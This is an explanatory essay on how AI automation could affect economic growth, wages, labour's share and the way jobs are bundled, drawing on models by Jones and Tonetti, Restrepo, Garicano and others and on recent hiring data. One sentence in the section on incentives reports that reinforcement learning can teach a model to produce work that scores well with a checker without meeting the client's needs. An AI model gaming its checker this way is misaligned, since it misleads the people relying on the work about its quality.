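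How much of this growth to credit to automation depends on what counts as automation. When a firm first switches a task to a machine, the machine costs about as much as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing. The gain comes as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti therefore calculated how much growth would have been lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks in some past year while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, puts the loss at around half of past growth. Their March draft puts it at 87 percent for private business if automation had stopped in 1950. For four industries, the loss if automation had stopped in 1987 ranges from 20 percent in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles.

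These figures are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. With an elasticity of 0.1, the 87 percent falls to 57 percent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, which would mean that productivity had fallen. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum by which machines outpaced people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. "About half" is a fair summary of the range, but it depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation.

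### How long weak links could delay faster growth

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model and let machines take over research tasks too. More output pays for more research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. They simulated this loop at two speeds.

In the slower version, machines keep improving relative to people as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible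 in reality, and here means that growth in the model speeds up without limit.

These dates have changed as the work has progressed. In January, when Jones and Tonetti were still using an elasticity of 0.5, their main simulation put incomes 19 percent above trend in 2060. Balsinde's summary of the February talk gives a delay of 75 years before growth explodes.

The long-run outcome in the model depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If they eventually do, growth explodes and labour's share of income falls to zero. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually drops towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, and labour's share rises towards 100 percent. In the slower version, growth looks almost the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not be evidence that the economy will keep needing people.

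Critics mostly accept that weak links matter but think the model makes automation too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that research in the model improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have good reason to direct research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI, or AI systems that multiply like an extra workforce. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

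The blog Bayesian Investor objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will be needed for at least several more decades to run a kindergarten classroom, rewire an old building or look after a confused patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and annual economic growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040.

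Jones can defend the slower version by pointing to the past 150 years, in which American income per person grew by about 2 percent a year. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and several made research more productive, yet none permanently raised the growth rate. Driverless cars are only now becoming common, more than 20 years after DARPA, an American military research agency, held a race for them in 2005. The faster version covers the possibility that AI breaks with this history.

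The history is good evidence that even very useful inventions take decades to change an economy, but weaker evidence about machines that can take over judgement. In Jones's matrix example, humans decided what to calculate, but Jaffe and Sherburn have since found that an AI model chose experiments more efficiently than the best of their experts. The critics have much less evidence about physical work, and general-purpose robots by 2030 are still only a forecast. The two versions are more useful for showing how much depends on the speed of automation than for predicting dates.

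Bayesian Investor also expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, but thinks they will mostly be things like energy. The production function does not require the scarce input to be human. A shortage of power stations could slow the economy as much as a shortage of nurses, but it would not make human work necessary if machines could build and run the power stations. Slow growth and continued dependence on human labour are therefore separate predictions, and the weak-link argument supports slow growth more strongly.

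### Why the last task is different

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) models a complex task as having two parts that are complements. People and machines are substitutes within any part that a machine can do. In this model, better machines make human labour more valuable as long as one part needs a person, but less valuable once machines can do both parts.

To put numbers on the hospital example, suppose tests and decisions have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, and there is one unit of human labour while the number of machines grows. Under partial automation, machines do all the tests and people make all the decisions. Under full automation, a machine can do either job as well as a person can.

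| Machines | Output, partial automation | Labour share | Output, full automation | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 90% | 5 | 10% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 50 | 1% |

With nine machines, moving from partial to full automation nearly triples output but cuts total pay from 1.62 to 0.5. Under partial automation, the shortage of people holds back output but also keeps their pay high. Growiec concludes that rising wages and stable employment are safe only while full automation is impossible.

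Growiec's real-world examples are less convincing than the model. Kodak employed about 145,000 people at its peak, while Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for about $1 billion in 2012. But Instagram depends on phones and networks that many other people build and run, so its small staff doesn't show that sharing a photograph no longer needs human work. Growiec also describes Amazon as getting books to customers without any human input, but people still work in its warehouses and drive its vans. Both companies needed fewer people for each sale, but neither had automated the whole chain.

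The move to full automation could also be more gradual than the table suggests. A machine that could make treatment decisions might at first cost far more than a doctor, so hospitals would keep their doctors. The machine's price would only set an upper limit on doctors' pay, an idea that the economist Pascual Restrepo has since developed for the whole economy. As the machine became cheaper, that limit would fall, and doctors could start to lose pay before any hospital had bought the machine.

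## What happens to wages when every essential task can be automated

In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to pay if machines could do every task an economy needs, including the doctor's decisions. Restrepo describes where such an economy would end up but gives no dates. The scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, stop at 2030.

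### Two premises and two kinds of work

Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that people know how to get every kind of valuable work done with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

A task can meet the first premise even if automating it would take so much compute that nobody would bother. But the premise also covers physical and social work. For physical work, Restrepo has computers control machinery and counts the machinery's energy use as part of compute. For social work, Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, as with an AI therapist that is available at any hour and never gets tired. This assumption could fail if customers simply prefer a person. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give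 the example of athletes, whose human effort is part of what spectators pay for. They also point out that the model needs only a weaker premise, that machines can do enough tasks for output to keep growing. Sport could therefore stay human without changing the model's results much.

The model divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work** has to grow without limit, or become ever more valuable, if output is to keep growing. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and policing.
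- **Supplementary work** can stay fixed while output grows, without becoming ever more valuable. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

Restrepo offers these examples only as illustrations, and some are debatable. A growing economy would presumably have more contract disputes, so judges may belong in the first group. The constant-elasticity formula, which gave the weak-link results, allows supplementary work only if tasks are perfect substitutes. Otherwise, a fixed task either limits output, as a weak link does, or rises in value without limit as output grows.

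From the two premises, Restrepo derives five main results:

1. Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.
2. Output becomes a sum, with one part coming from compute and another from people.
3. Output grows at the same rate as compute.
4. No wage ends up above the value of the compute it would take to replace the worker.
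5. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero and compute's share rises towards 100 percent.

The first result holds because firms could eventually raise output by moving some compute to any bottleneck task that only people did. The amount of that task done would stay fixed while compute expanded everything else, so the task would become increasingly valuable.

### Why compute and labour add up instead of multiplying

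Suppose a hospital's output is √(tests × treatment decisions), and its staff can do as much of either task as 100 units of compute could. As long as machines can only run tests, the staff make all the decisions, and output is √(compute × 100). Half of this output pays for the machines and half pays the staff. Adding machines therefore raises the staff's pay, because each decision can draw on more tests.

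Once machines can make decisions too, the hospital can pool staff and machines and split the total equally between the two tasks:

output = √(total ÷ 2 × total ÷ 2) = (compute + 100) ÷ 2

Each unit now adds half a unit of output, whether it comes from a person or a machine, and however many machines there are.

| Machine compute | Output, machines run tests only | Wage bill | Output, machines do both tasks | Wage bill | Labour share |
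|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 900 | 300 | 150 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 995 | 497 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

When machines can do both tasks, output rises fiftyfold from the first row to the last, but the wage bill doesn't change. In Restrepo's general model, the percentages in the last column are a ceiling on the labour share:

ceiling on labour share = compute needed to replace all workers ÷ (that amount + machine compute)

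A similar limit applies to each worker's wage. Suppose it takes 1 unit of compute to replace an hour of a nurse's record-keeping and 20 units to replace an hour of calming frightened patients. If a unit costs $2, the hospital would pay the nurse at most $40 an hour, and would get the most value by having the nurse calm patients while a machine keeps the records. The wage stays above zero because each hour the nurse spends with patients frees 20 units of compute for other uses.

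People in supplementary work that firms never automate earn less than this ceiling, because if their pay reached it, automating the work would become worthwhile. These jobs can be stable because enough people will do them for less than the machine would cost.

The world is probably still far from the point where machine compute greatly exceeds the compute supplied by human work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, puts the total for the world's AI computers at about 10²² in 2025. Eight billion brains would therefore have 8,000 to 800,000 times the capacity of those computers. If AI compute doubled every year, it would match the brains in 13 to 20 years, which would lower the ceiling on the labour share to 50 percent. This calculation is very rough, since a brain's raw speed may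 be a poor guide to how much compute an AI system needs to do a person's job.

### Why comparative advantage does not keep people necessary

A common objection is that people will always have paid work because of comparative advantage. In Ricardo's theory of trade, two parties gain if each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least, even if one is better at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies this to AI. Suppose a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the compute to see patients would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human should see them despite being only a fifth as productive.

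Smith argues that no amount of compute would change this, because as AI makes society richer, people find more valuable uses for it. There would therefore always be a better use for compute than doing the least valuable jobs. People made rich by AI might even pay $2,000 for an appointment with a human doctor.

Restrepo replies that this division of labour cannot last if both jobs are bottlenecks. As compute grew, Smith's economy would have more and more engineering but the same number of appointments, so appointments would become more valuable. Suppose their price doubled while a unit of compute still earned $2,000 in engineering. The human doctor would earn $400 an hour, but a unit of compute could now also earn $2,000 as a doctor, so its owners would start using compute for both jobs. From then on, an hour of the doctor's work would replace a fifth of a unit of compute and could earn no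 more than a fifth of that unit's price.

This is consistent with Ricardo, whose two-country example requires only one country to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. In Restrepo's model, AGI corresponds to the large country. Smith and Restrepo still disagree about the price of compute. Smith expects the value of compute's best alternative use to rise without limit, whereas in Restrepo's basic model more compute raises total output but the value of an extra unit settles at a constant.

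Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect some paid work to remain, but, as *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* points out, it does not guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. Similarly, people still keep horses for entertainment, but they keep far fewer horses than they did before the car.

Paid work can survive even when the economy doesn't need it. In the last row of the table, the hospital employs all its staff whether or not machines can make decisions. If all the staff walked out, output would fall to zero if machines could only run tests, but by just 1 percent if they could also make decisions. Restrepo's title refers to this difference between being employed and being needed: today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, but in an AGI economy they would hardly be missed.

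### Whether wages would end up above today's

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. The proof goes like this:

1. Imagine that a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces exactly as people did before.
2. Assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. The group then produces as much per person as workers used to earn.
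3. The rest of the economy loses the group's contribution, which equals its pay in the AGI economy.
4. A competitive economy is already efficient, so the move cannot raise total output. Pay in the AGI economy must therefore be at least as high as it was before.

In this proof, "before" means an economy with no compute. People today use a great deal of compute, so a zone that reproduced today's economy would have to take computers away from everyone else, and step 3 does not count that loss. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents the result as reassurance that workers as a group will not be worse off, without mentioning that the comparison is with an economy that has no compute.

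In the hospital example, the effect of full automation on wages depends on the starting point. With no machines, the staff would divide their time between the two tasks, produce 50 and earn all of it. Full automation also leaves them with 50, so Restrepo's result holds. But if the hospital already had 900 units of compute running tests, its staff would be earning 150, and full automation would cut their pay by two thirds. Thompson and colleagues likewise object that workers might not gain from going from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job.

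Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, likewise find that full automation returns wages to the level they would have had with no automation. In their model, wages can start to fall while some tasks still need people, because workers who lose other tasks crowd into the ones that remain, and those tasks keep wages up only while workers are scarce. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, that scarcity ends once machines can do ten elevenths (about 91 percent) of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.2, wages drop by about 85 percent as the automated share rises from roughly 83 to 91 percent. Wages can recover if capital catches up. In one simulation, wages collapse after a burst of automation, then start to rise again around year nine because a long tail of tasks still needs people.

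Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh's method cannot establish where wages would settle, because the answer depends on which parameter they hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people. An equally defensible choice would give a different wage. Trammell compares the arrival of robots to an increase in population, which leaves wages unchanged if tools and equipment grow in proportion. If robots are expensive to build compared with tools, more of the new wealth goes into tools that make people productive and wages rise, whereas wages fall if robots are cheap.

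New technology could raise wages even after full automation. Restrepo extends the model by letting compute do scientific research, which makes both machines and people more productive. If compute grew by 20 percent a year, and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (a value of 2 for Restrepo's parameter), technology would improve by 10 percent a year. Output would then grow by about 30 percent a year and wages by 10 percent. The wage bill in the table stays flat only if technology does not improve, although labour's share would fall towards zero either way.

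So Restrepo's proof does not show that average wages would end up above today's, though they might if replacing a person stayed expensive or technology improved quickly. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on natural resources.

### How scarce land or energy could push wages below subsistence

Restrepo's proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, the zone without AI would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a production function that includes land:

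output = technology × labourᵃ × capitalᵇ × landᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

AGI systems count as labour here, so investment can add labour and capital, but not land. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n, wages are multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, doubling labour and capital would lower wages by about 7 percent, a thousandfold increase would lower them by half, and a millionfold increase by three quarters.

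Before the Industrial Revolution, limited farmland kept wages near subsistence, the minimum a person needs to live. Wages could not stay below that level, because people would starve and labour would become scarce again. AGI would remove this floor. Its owners would keep running it as long as its output covered its costs, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. If that happened, people could still live on other income.

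How soon this could happen depends on technology. In the example with a thousandfold increase in labour and capital, doubling the technology term would cancel the fall in wages. Barnett accepts that wages might rise for many years, but expects innovation to run into physical limits eventually. Even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that growth must end within 30,000 years, but a weak argument that it will end within 100, unless AGI speeds up research enough to exhaust most possible inventions.

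Trammell also thinks the drag from natural resources is weak at present, because only a small share of income pays for them. But if other inputs could not easily replace land, its owners would receive a growing share of total income as it became scarcer, and wages would fall faster than in the example. Korinek and Suh find a large effect even when the fixed resource's share stays at 10 percent. In their simulation, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always need a person. The fixed resource lowers the return on further investment, so capital stops growing fast enough to keep up with automation.

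Smith agrees that scarce resources could defeat the comparative advantage argument, which requires a constraint on AI that does not apply to people. Compute is such a constraint, and the rising cost of chip factories may keep it in place, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Introducing a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith calls AI's use of land and energy the main economic danger and supports some limits on data centres.

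In the model from *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), cheaper automated goods raise the rent on a fixed resource, such as land, only if people end up spending less on those goods, which leaves them more money to bid for the resource. Restrepo adds that AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, wages and income from land together would still be higher than in an economy without compute, though this would be little help to workers who own no land.

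### Two routes to full automation

Restrepo describes two extreme ways an economy could reach full automation. In one, a transition limited by compute, people know how to automate a task before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Firms start with the tasks that need the least compute, and workers gradually move to the others. Workers' wages dip while they are leaving a task and then rise again, but total wages rise throughout. By the time firms automate an occupation's last task, its wage already equals the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, so it doesn't drop suddenly.

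In a transition limited by algorithms, compute is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate some of the work. Once someone finds a method for a task, firms adopt it immediately, so employment in that task drops suddenly and wages can jump up or down. When machines take over an occupation's last task, its wage has to fall, because the workers lose the premium they earned for being the only ones who could do that task.

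In the hospital with 900 units of compute, a new method for automating decisions would immediately cut the wage bill from 150 to 50 and raise output from 300 to 500. If the method had been available from the start, the wage bill would always have been 50. A smooth transition can spare workers a sudden loss partly because they never earn the premium.

Current evidence is mixed on whether automation is limited by what models can do or by the cost of compute. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research judgement, an AI model cost far less than an expert. Compute was already cheap enough for that work, and the obstacle had been finding a capable model. But Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They expect that some tasks will need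 better algorithms to be automated and others will need cheaper compute.

Construction workers on data centres earn about 32 percent more than those on other projects, and Lichtenberg sees this as a sign of the algorithm-limited transition. This is weak evidence, because a building boom would raise their pay even if AI were not automating any work.

Compute might also grow too slowly for Restrepo's second premise to matter soon. Thompson and colleagues report that annual gains in processor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Those figures are old and cover general-purpose processors, and AI chips kept improving for longer. Better algorithms also improved language models as much from 2014 to 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

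Physical work could take much longer to automate than cognitive work. In an example by Bara, physical tasks need 10 million times as much compute as cognitive tasks, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, and in between labour keeps about half of all income. The example has only about half a million workers, and both dates would be about 35 years later with a thousand times as many. Bara also shows that labour would permanently keep a positive share of income if machines could never do some essential physical task, a possibility that Restrepo's first premise rules out.

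Automation also requires spending on compute, and workers' savings provide part of the money for investment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that very rapid automation could undermine itself by cutting the wages that help finance it. The process becomes self-sustaining once the owners of machines and AI save enough of their own income to fund further automation.

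Their model also treats jobs as bundles of tasks. A job stays with a person as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a human. Close to full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer of these jobs are left, even while average pay in them holds steady or rises. Average pay would then not reflect most of the income workers had lost.

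## How jobs and firms are built around human abilities and limits

When only one of a job's tasks still needs a human, whether the job survives depends on why employers grouped its tasks together. They did so partly because people take years to train, can attend to only one thing at a time, and have interests of their own. Ranks, bonuses and junior posts are also partly ways to get complex work done despite these limits, only some of which AI systems share.

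### Why employers hire for jobs instead of tasks

A hospital could in principle hire a different person for every dressing, injection and conversation. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that using the market this way has costs, because someone has to find each supplier, agree a price and write a contract. An employment contract replaces thousands of these bargains with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

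Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy explained in 1992 how far firms should divide work among specialists. People who specialise get better at what they do, but every extra specialist adds a handover where information can get lost. Firms therefore stop dividing work when the losses from coordinating another specialist would outweigh the gain in skill. For example, a nurse may draw blood less skilfully than someone who does nothing else, but the nurse already knows that the patient fainted last time, while a specialist would have to be told.

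AI weakens the case for specialising because one model can draw on the knowledge of many occupations. Copies of a model can also quickly pass each other a full record of their work. Handovers between AI and people are still slow because a person has to read the record and decide whether to trust it. AI could shrink firms by making contracts cheaper to negotiate, so that they buy in more of their work, or enlarge them by making staff cheaper to coordinate, so that they do more of it themselves.

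### Why hard problems go to senior staff

The economist Luis Garicano explained ranks as a way to save on training in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Most problems are common and a few are rare, so a firm can train most of its staff for the common ones and have them pass the rest to a few experts. If each junior takes on one problem an hour, then:

juniors per expert = 1 ÷ (share of problems passed up × hours the expert needs for each)

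Suppose junior doctors see one patient an hour and can deal with 80 percent of them, and a senior doctor needs half an hour for each of the others. One senior doctor can then support 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) = 10 juniors. If juniors cost $50 an hour and the senior doctor $150, the team treats ten patients an hour for $650, or $65 each. Senior doctors working alone and seeing one patient an hour would cost $150 per patient.

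The formula also gives the maximum number of people one manager can supervise. With an eleventh junior, patients would have to wait unless the juniors learned to pass fewer cases up. Managers also have to check work, settle disputes and assess their staff, so real teams may have to be smaller.

Garicano has described two places that AI could take in a hierarchy, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). One is below the expert, doing the juniors' work. In the hospital, the result would depend heavily on how much checking the senior doctor had to do:

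| Who sees patients first | Share passed up | Time spent checking every case | Patients per senior doctor per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 20% | None | 10 |
| AI | 5% | None | 40 |
| AI | 5% | 3 minutes | 13 |
| AI | 0% | 3 minutes | 20 |

One senior doctor could oversee 40 patients an hour if the AI system reliably recognised the cases it could not solve. Without that reliability, the doctor would have to look at every case and could oversee at most 20 patients an hour, even if the system never made a mistake. Human attention would limit output until the hospital trusted the system enough to stop checking every case.

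AI could also sit above less-trained people and advise them. If its advice let junior doctors handle 95 percent of cases, each senior doctor could support 40 juniors, and the hospital would need fewer senior doctors. Garicano thinks this arrangement could reduce inequality. The original reason for ranks largely disappears among AI systems, because copying an expert model costs far less than training a human expert. A firm might still send easy problems to a small model and hard ones to a larger one to save compute.

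Managers also decide matters that no contract covers. Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The task is not the job* gives the example of an electrician and a plumber who need the same wall on the same day. AI could propose a schedule, but one of them has to accept losing. Garicano argues that people accept such decisions when the process looks fair and the person deciding will bear the consequences. This part of management depends on trust and legal institutions as well as ability, so better models alone would not be enough to automate it.

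### Why people need incentives

Employers can rarely see how much effort someone puts into complex work, so they try to make effort worthwhile. Salespeople earn commissions, junior lawyers compete for partnerships, and some firms pay more than their competitors so that staff will work to keep their jobs. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Nurses paid per injection, for example, might give injections quickly and spend little time comforting patients.

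A firm doesn't need to offer an AI system a bonus or promotion to make it work. But a version of the measurement problem remains, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever a checker can score, and a model may learn to produce work that scores well without meeting the client's needs. AI can also make it harder to decide what to pay the people who work with it. If a model drafts a contract and a lawyer edits it, the firm may struggle to tell how much the lawyer contributed.

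### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) applies the idea of coordination costs to AI. In its model, a job has two tasks, and AI can do one of them. The firm can keep the job whole and let AI assist the worker, or let AI do its task alone and pay a person only for the other. The job shrinks in a weak bundle, where separating the tasks costs the firm little, but the worker keeps the whole job in a strong bundle, where separating them costs a lot.

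For example, suppose an adviser earning $50 an hour spends four hours on record-keeping and four hours on advice for each client. If AI helps her do the records in two hours, the wage cost falls from $400 to $300. If AI does all the records alone, the wage cost falls to $200, but she has to take time to understand records she didn't prepare. The firm would split the job between her and the AI only if this handover cost less than the extra $100 saved in wages.

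Bundling keeps a person in the job, but the number of people the firm employs depends on demand. Even with the strong bundle, each client takes six hours of the worker's time instead of eight, so the firm needs a third more clients to keep everyone employed. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each go from making one calculator a day to making ten. If customers buy no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs.

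Accounting illustrates both kinds of bundle. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94 percent chance that machines would take over the work of accountants and auditors. Silicon Continent reports that the United States now has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5 percent growth in their jobs through 2034 but a 6 percent fall for bookkeeping and accounting clerks. Garicano's explanation is that recording transactions is easy to separate from other work, whereas an accountant has to apply tax law to a particular client and take responsibility for the result.

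The employment figure is good evidence that a high automation score does not mean a job will soon disappear. The contrast between the two occupations is weaker evidence because it compares forecasts. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, note that the government's occupational forecasts have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends.

Garicano gives three reasons why tasks can be costly to separate:

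- Nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a software bug may turn into a delicate complaint, and switching between AI and a person each time is expensive. A customer service firm in Hangzhou still keeps human agents for this reason after two years with its own AI model.
- Doing one task improves another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
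- It is hard to tell who contributed what to a joint product, so clients want one person to answer for all of it.

Travel agents show what can happen when these conditions are weak. Their employment in the United States has fallen by more than 60 percent since the dot-com peak, as customers took over searching and booking. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 to 99 percent of the private-sector average, probably because the work changed and the lowest earners left.

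A strong bundle can also weaken. In the talk, Garicano called unbundling the real threat to workers. If AI made handovers easy, a job might shrink to tasks that many more people could do, and its pay would fall. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) likewise finds that AI can change which tasks belong together by reducing the information lost between them, without automating any. Garicano admits there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

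### When AI does several steps in a row

Demirer and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion from the same handover costs. They describe a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the three middle steps separately, the data scientist has to check its output three times, but if AI does them as a chain, passing its own output from one step to the next, the data scientist checks only the report.

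Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and AI starts again whenever the check finds a failure. AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at fetching data, 80 percent at analysis and 90 percent at drafting. The data scientist could do the analysis in 12 minutes.

1. AI doing only the analysis would take 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 minutes of the data scientist's time. The person is therefore slightly better at this step.
2. If AI fetches the data and drafts the report while the person does the analysis, the total is 10 ÷ 0.9 + 12 + 10 ÷ 0.9 = 34.2 minutes.
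3. If AI does all three steps as a chain, the total is 10 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 15.4 minutes.

Giving AI the analysis more than halves the time the work takes, even though the person does that step better. It would still be faster unless AI's success rate at analysis fell below about 36 percent. Because handing work over takes time, a task tends to go to whoever does the steps around it, whether that is people or AI.

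The calculation assumes that one check catches every mistake and takes no longer for a chain of steps than for a single step. But a well-written report can hide a faulty analysis, and finding the fault may mean redoing much of the work. When mistakes are costly and hard to see, a firm has good reason to keep a person checking the work between steps.

Demirer and colleagues also compared occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI. They found that occupations where those steps were scattered through the workflow used AI for less of their work. They contrast lecturing, where much of the preparation comes in one block, with tutoring, where a teacher must constantly respond to the student. This supports the theory, but the order of the steps came from a GPT model, and nobody checked that order against real workplaces in the data.

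A firm also has more incentive to automate a job's remaining tasks as fewer of them need a person. Imas imagines a $10 million investment that automates one task. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm saves only some of that person's time, but if it is the last task that needs a person, the firm saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, whose work AI can assist in many more ways.

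### What employers have done so far

The clearest signs of change are in the hiring of young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could affect.

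Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as much as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. The researchers found no such pattern where people mainly use it to support their own work.

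It is less certain that AI caused the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. This adjustment might remove the effect of some other shock to graduates, or it might remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic and were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT was released. But the gains from that boom had disappeared by late 2022, and the relative decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

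The gap may be smaller across the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, although the two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services. A fall in junior white-collar hiring therefore looks real, but 19 percent is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

In Denmark, researchers could also see which firms had adopted AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared the earnings and hours of adopters and similar non-adopters before and after ChatGPT arrived. The differences were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed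 occupations fell in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

This is strong evidence that chatbots had not changed average pay or hours for their users by the end of 2024. It doesn't cover the more capable agents that came later, and the comparison would miss an effect on all firms at once, for example if managers everywhere postponed hiring until they knew what AI could do. The work did change, however. At workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI's output. Freund and Mann (2025) similarly argue that automation changes the tasks within jobs long before it eliminates the jobs.

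Massenkoff and McCrory studied American unemployment using a measure of exposure to AI that combines what AI could do with how people use Claude at work. They found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers compared with those with no exposure. Their method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14 percent, but this result was barely statistically significant.

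Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that these are announcements and that some of the cuts may never have happened. The count also leaves out hiring freezes and posts that firms did not refill, which the payroll data suggest matter more. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A separate tally by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas went from 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, so little can be concluded from a single month.

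IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports Goldman's estimate that AI was removing about 25,000 American jobs a month by replacing people and adding 9,000 by making them more productive. The net loss of 16,000 jobs a month adds up to roughly 0.1 percent of employment a year. Some occupations have done far worse. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos que las empresas atribuyeron* (2026) reports that employment in American call centres is 39 percent below its trend.

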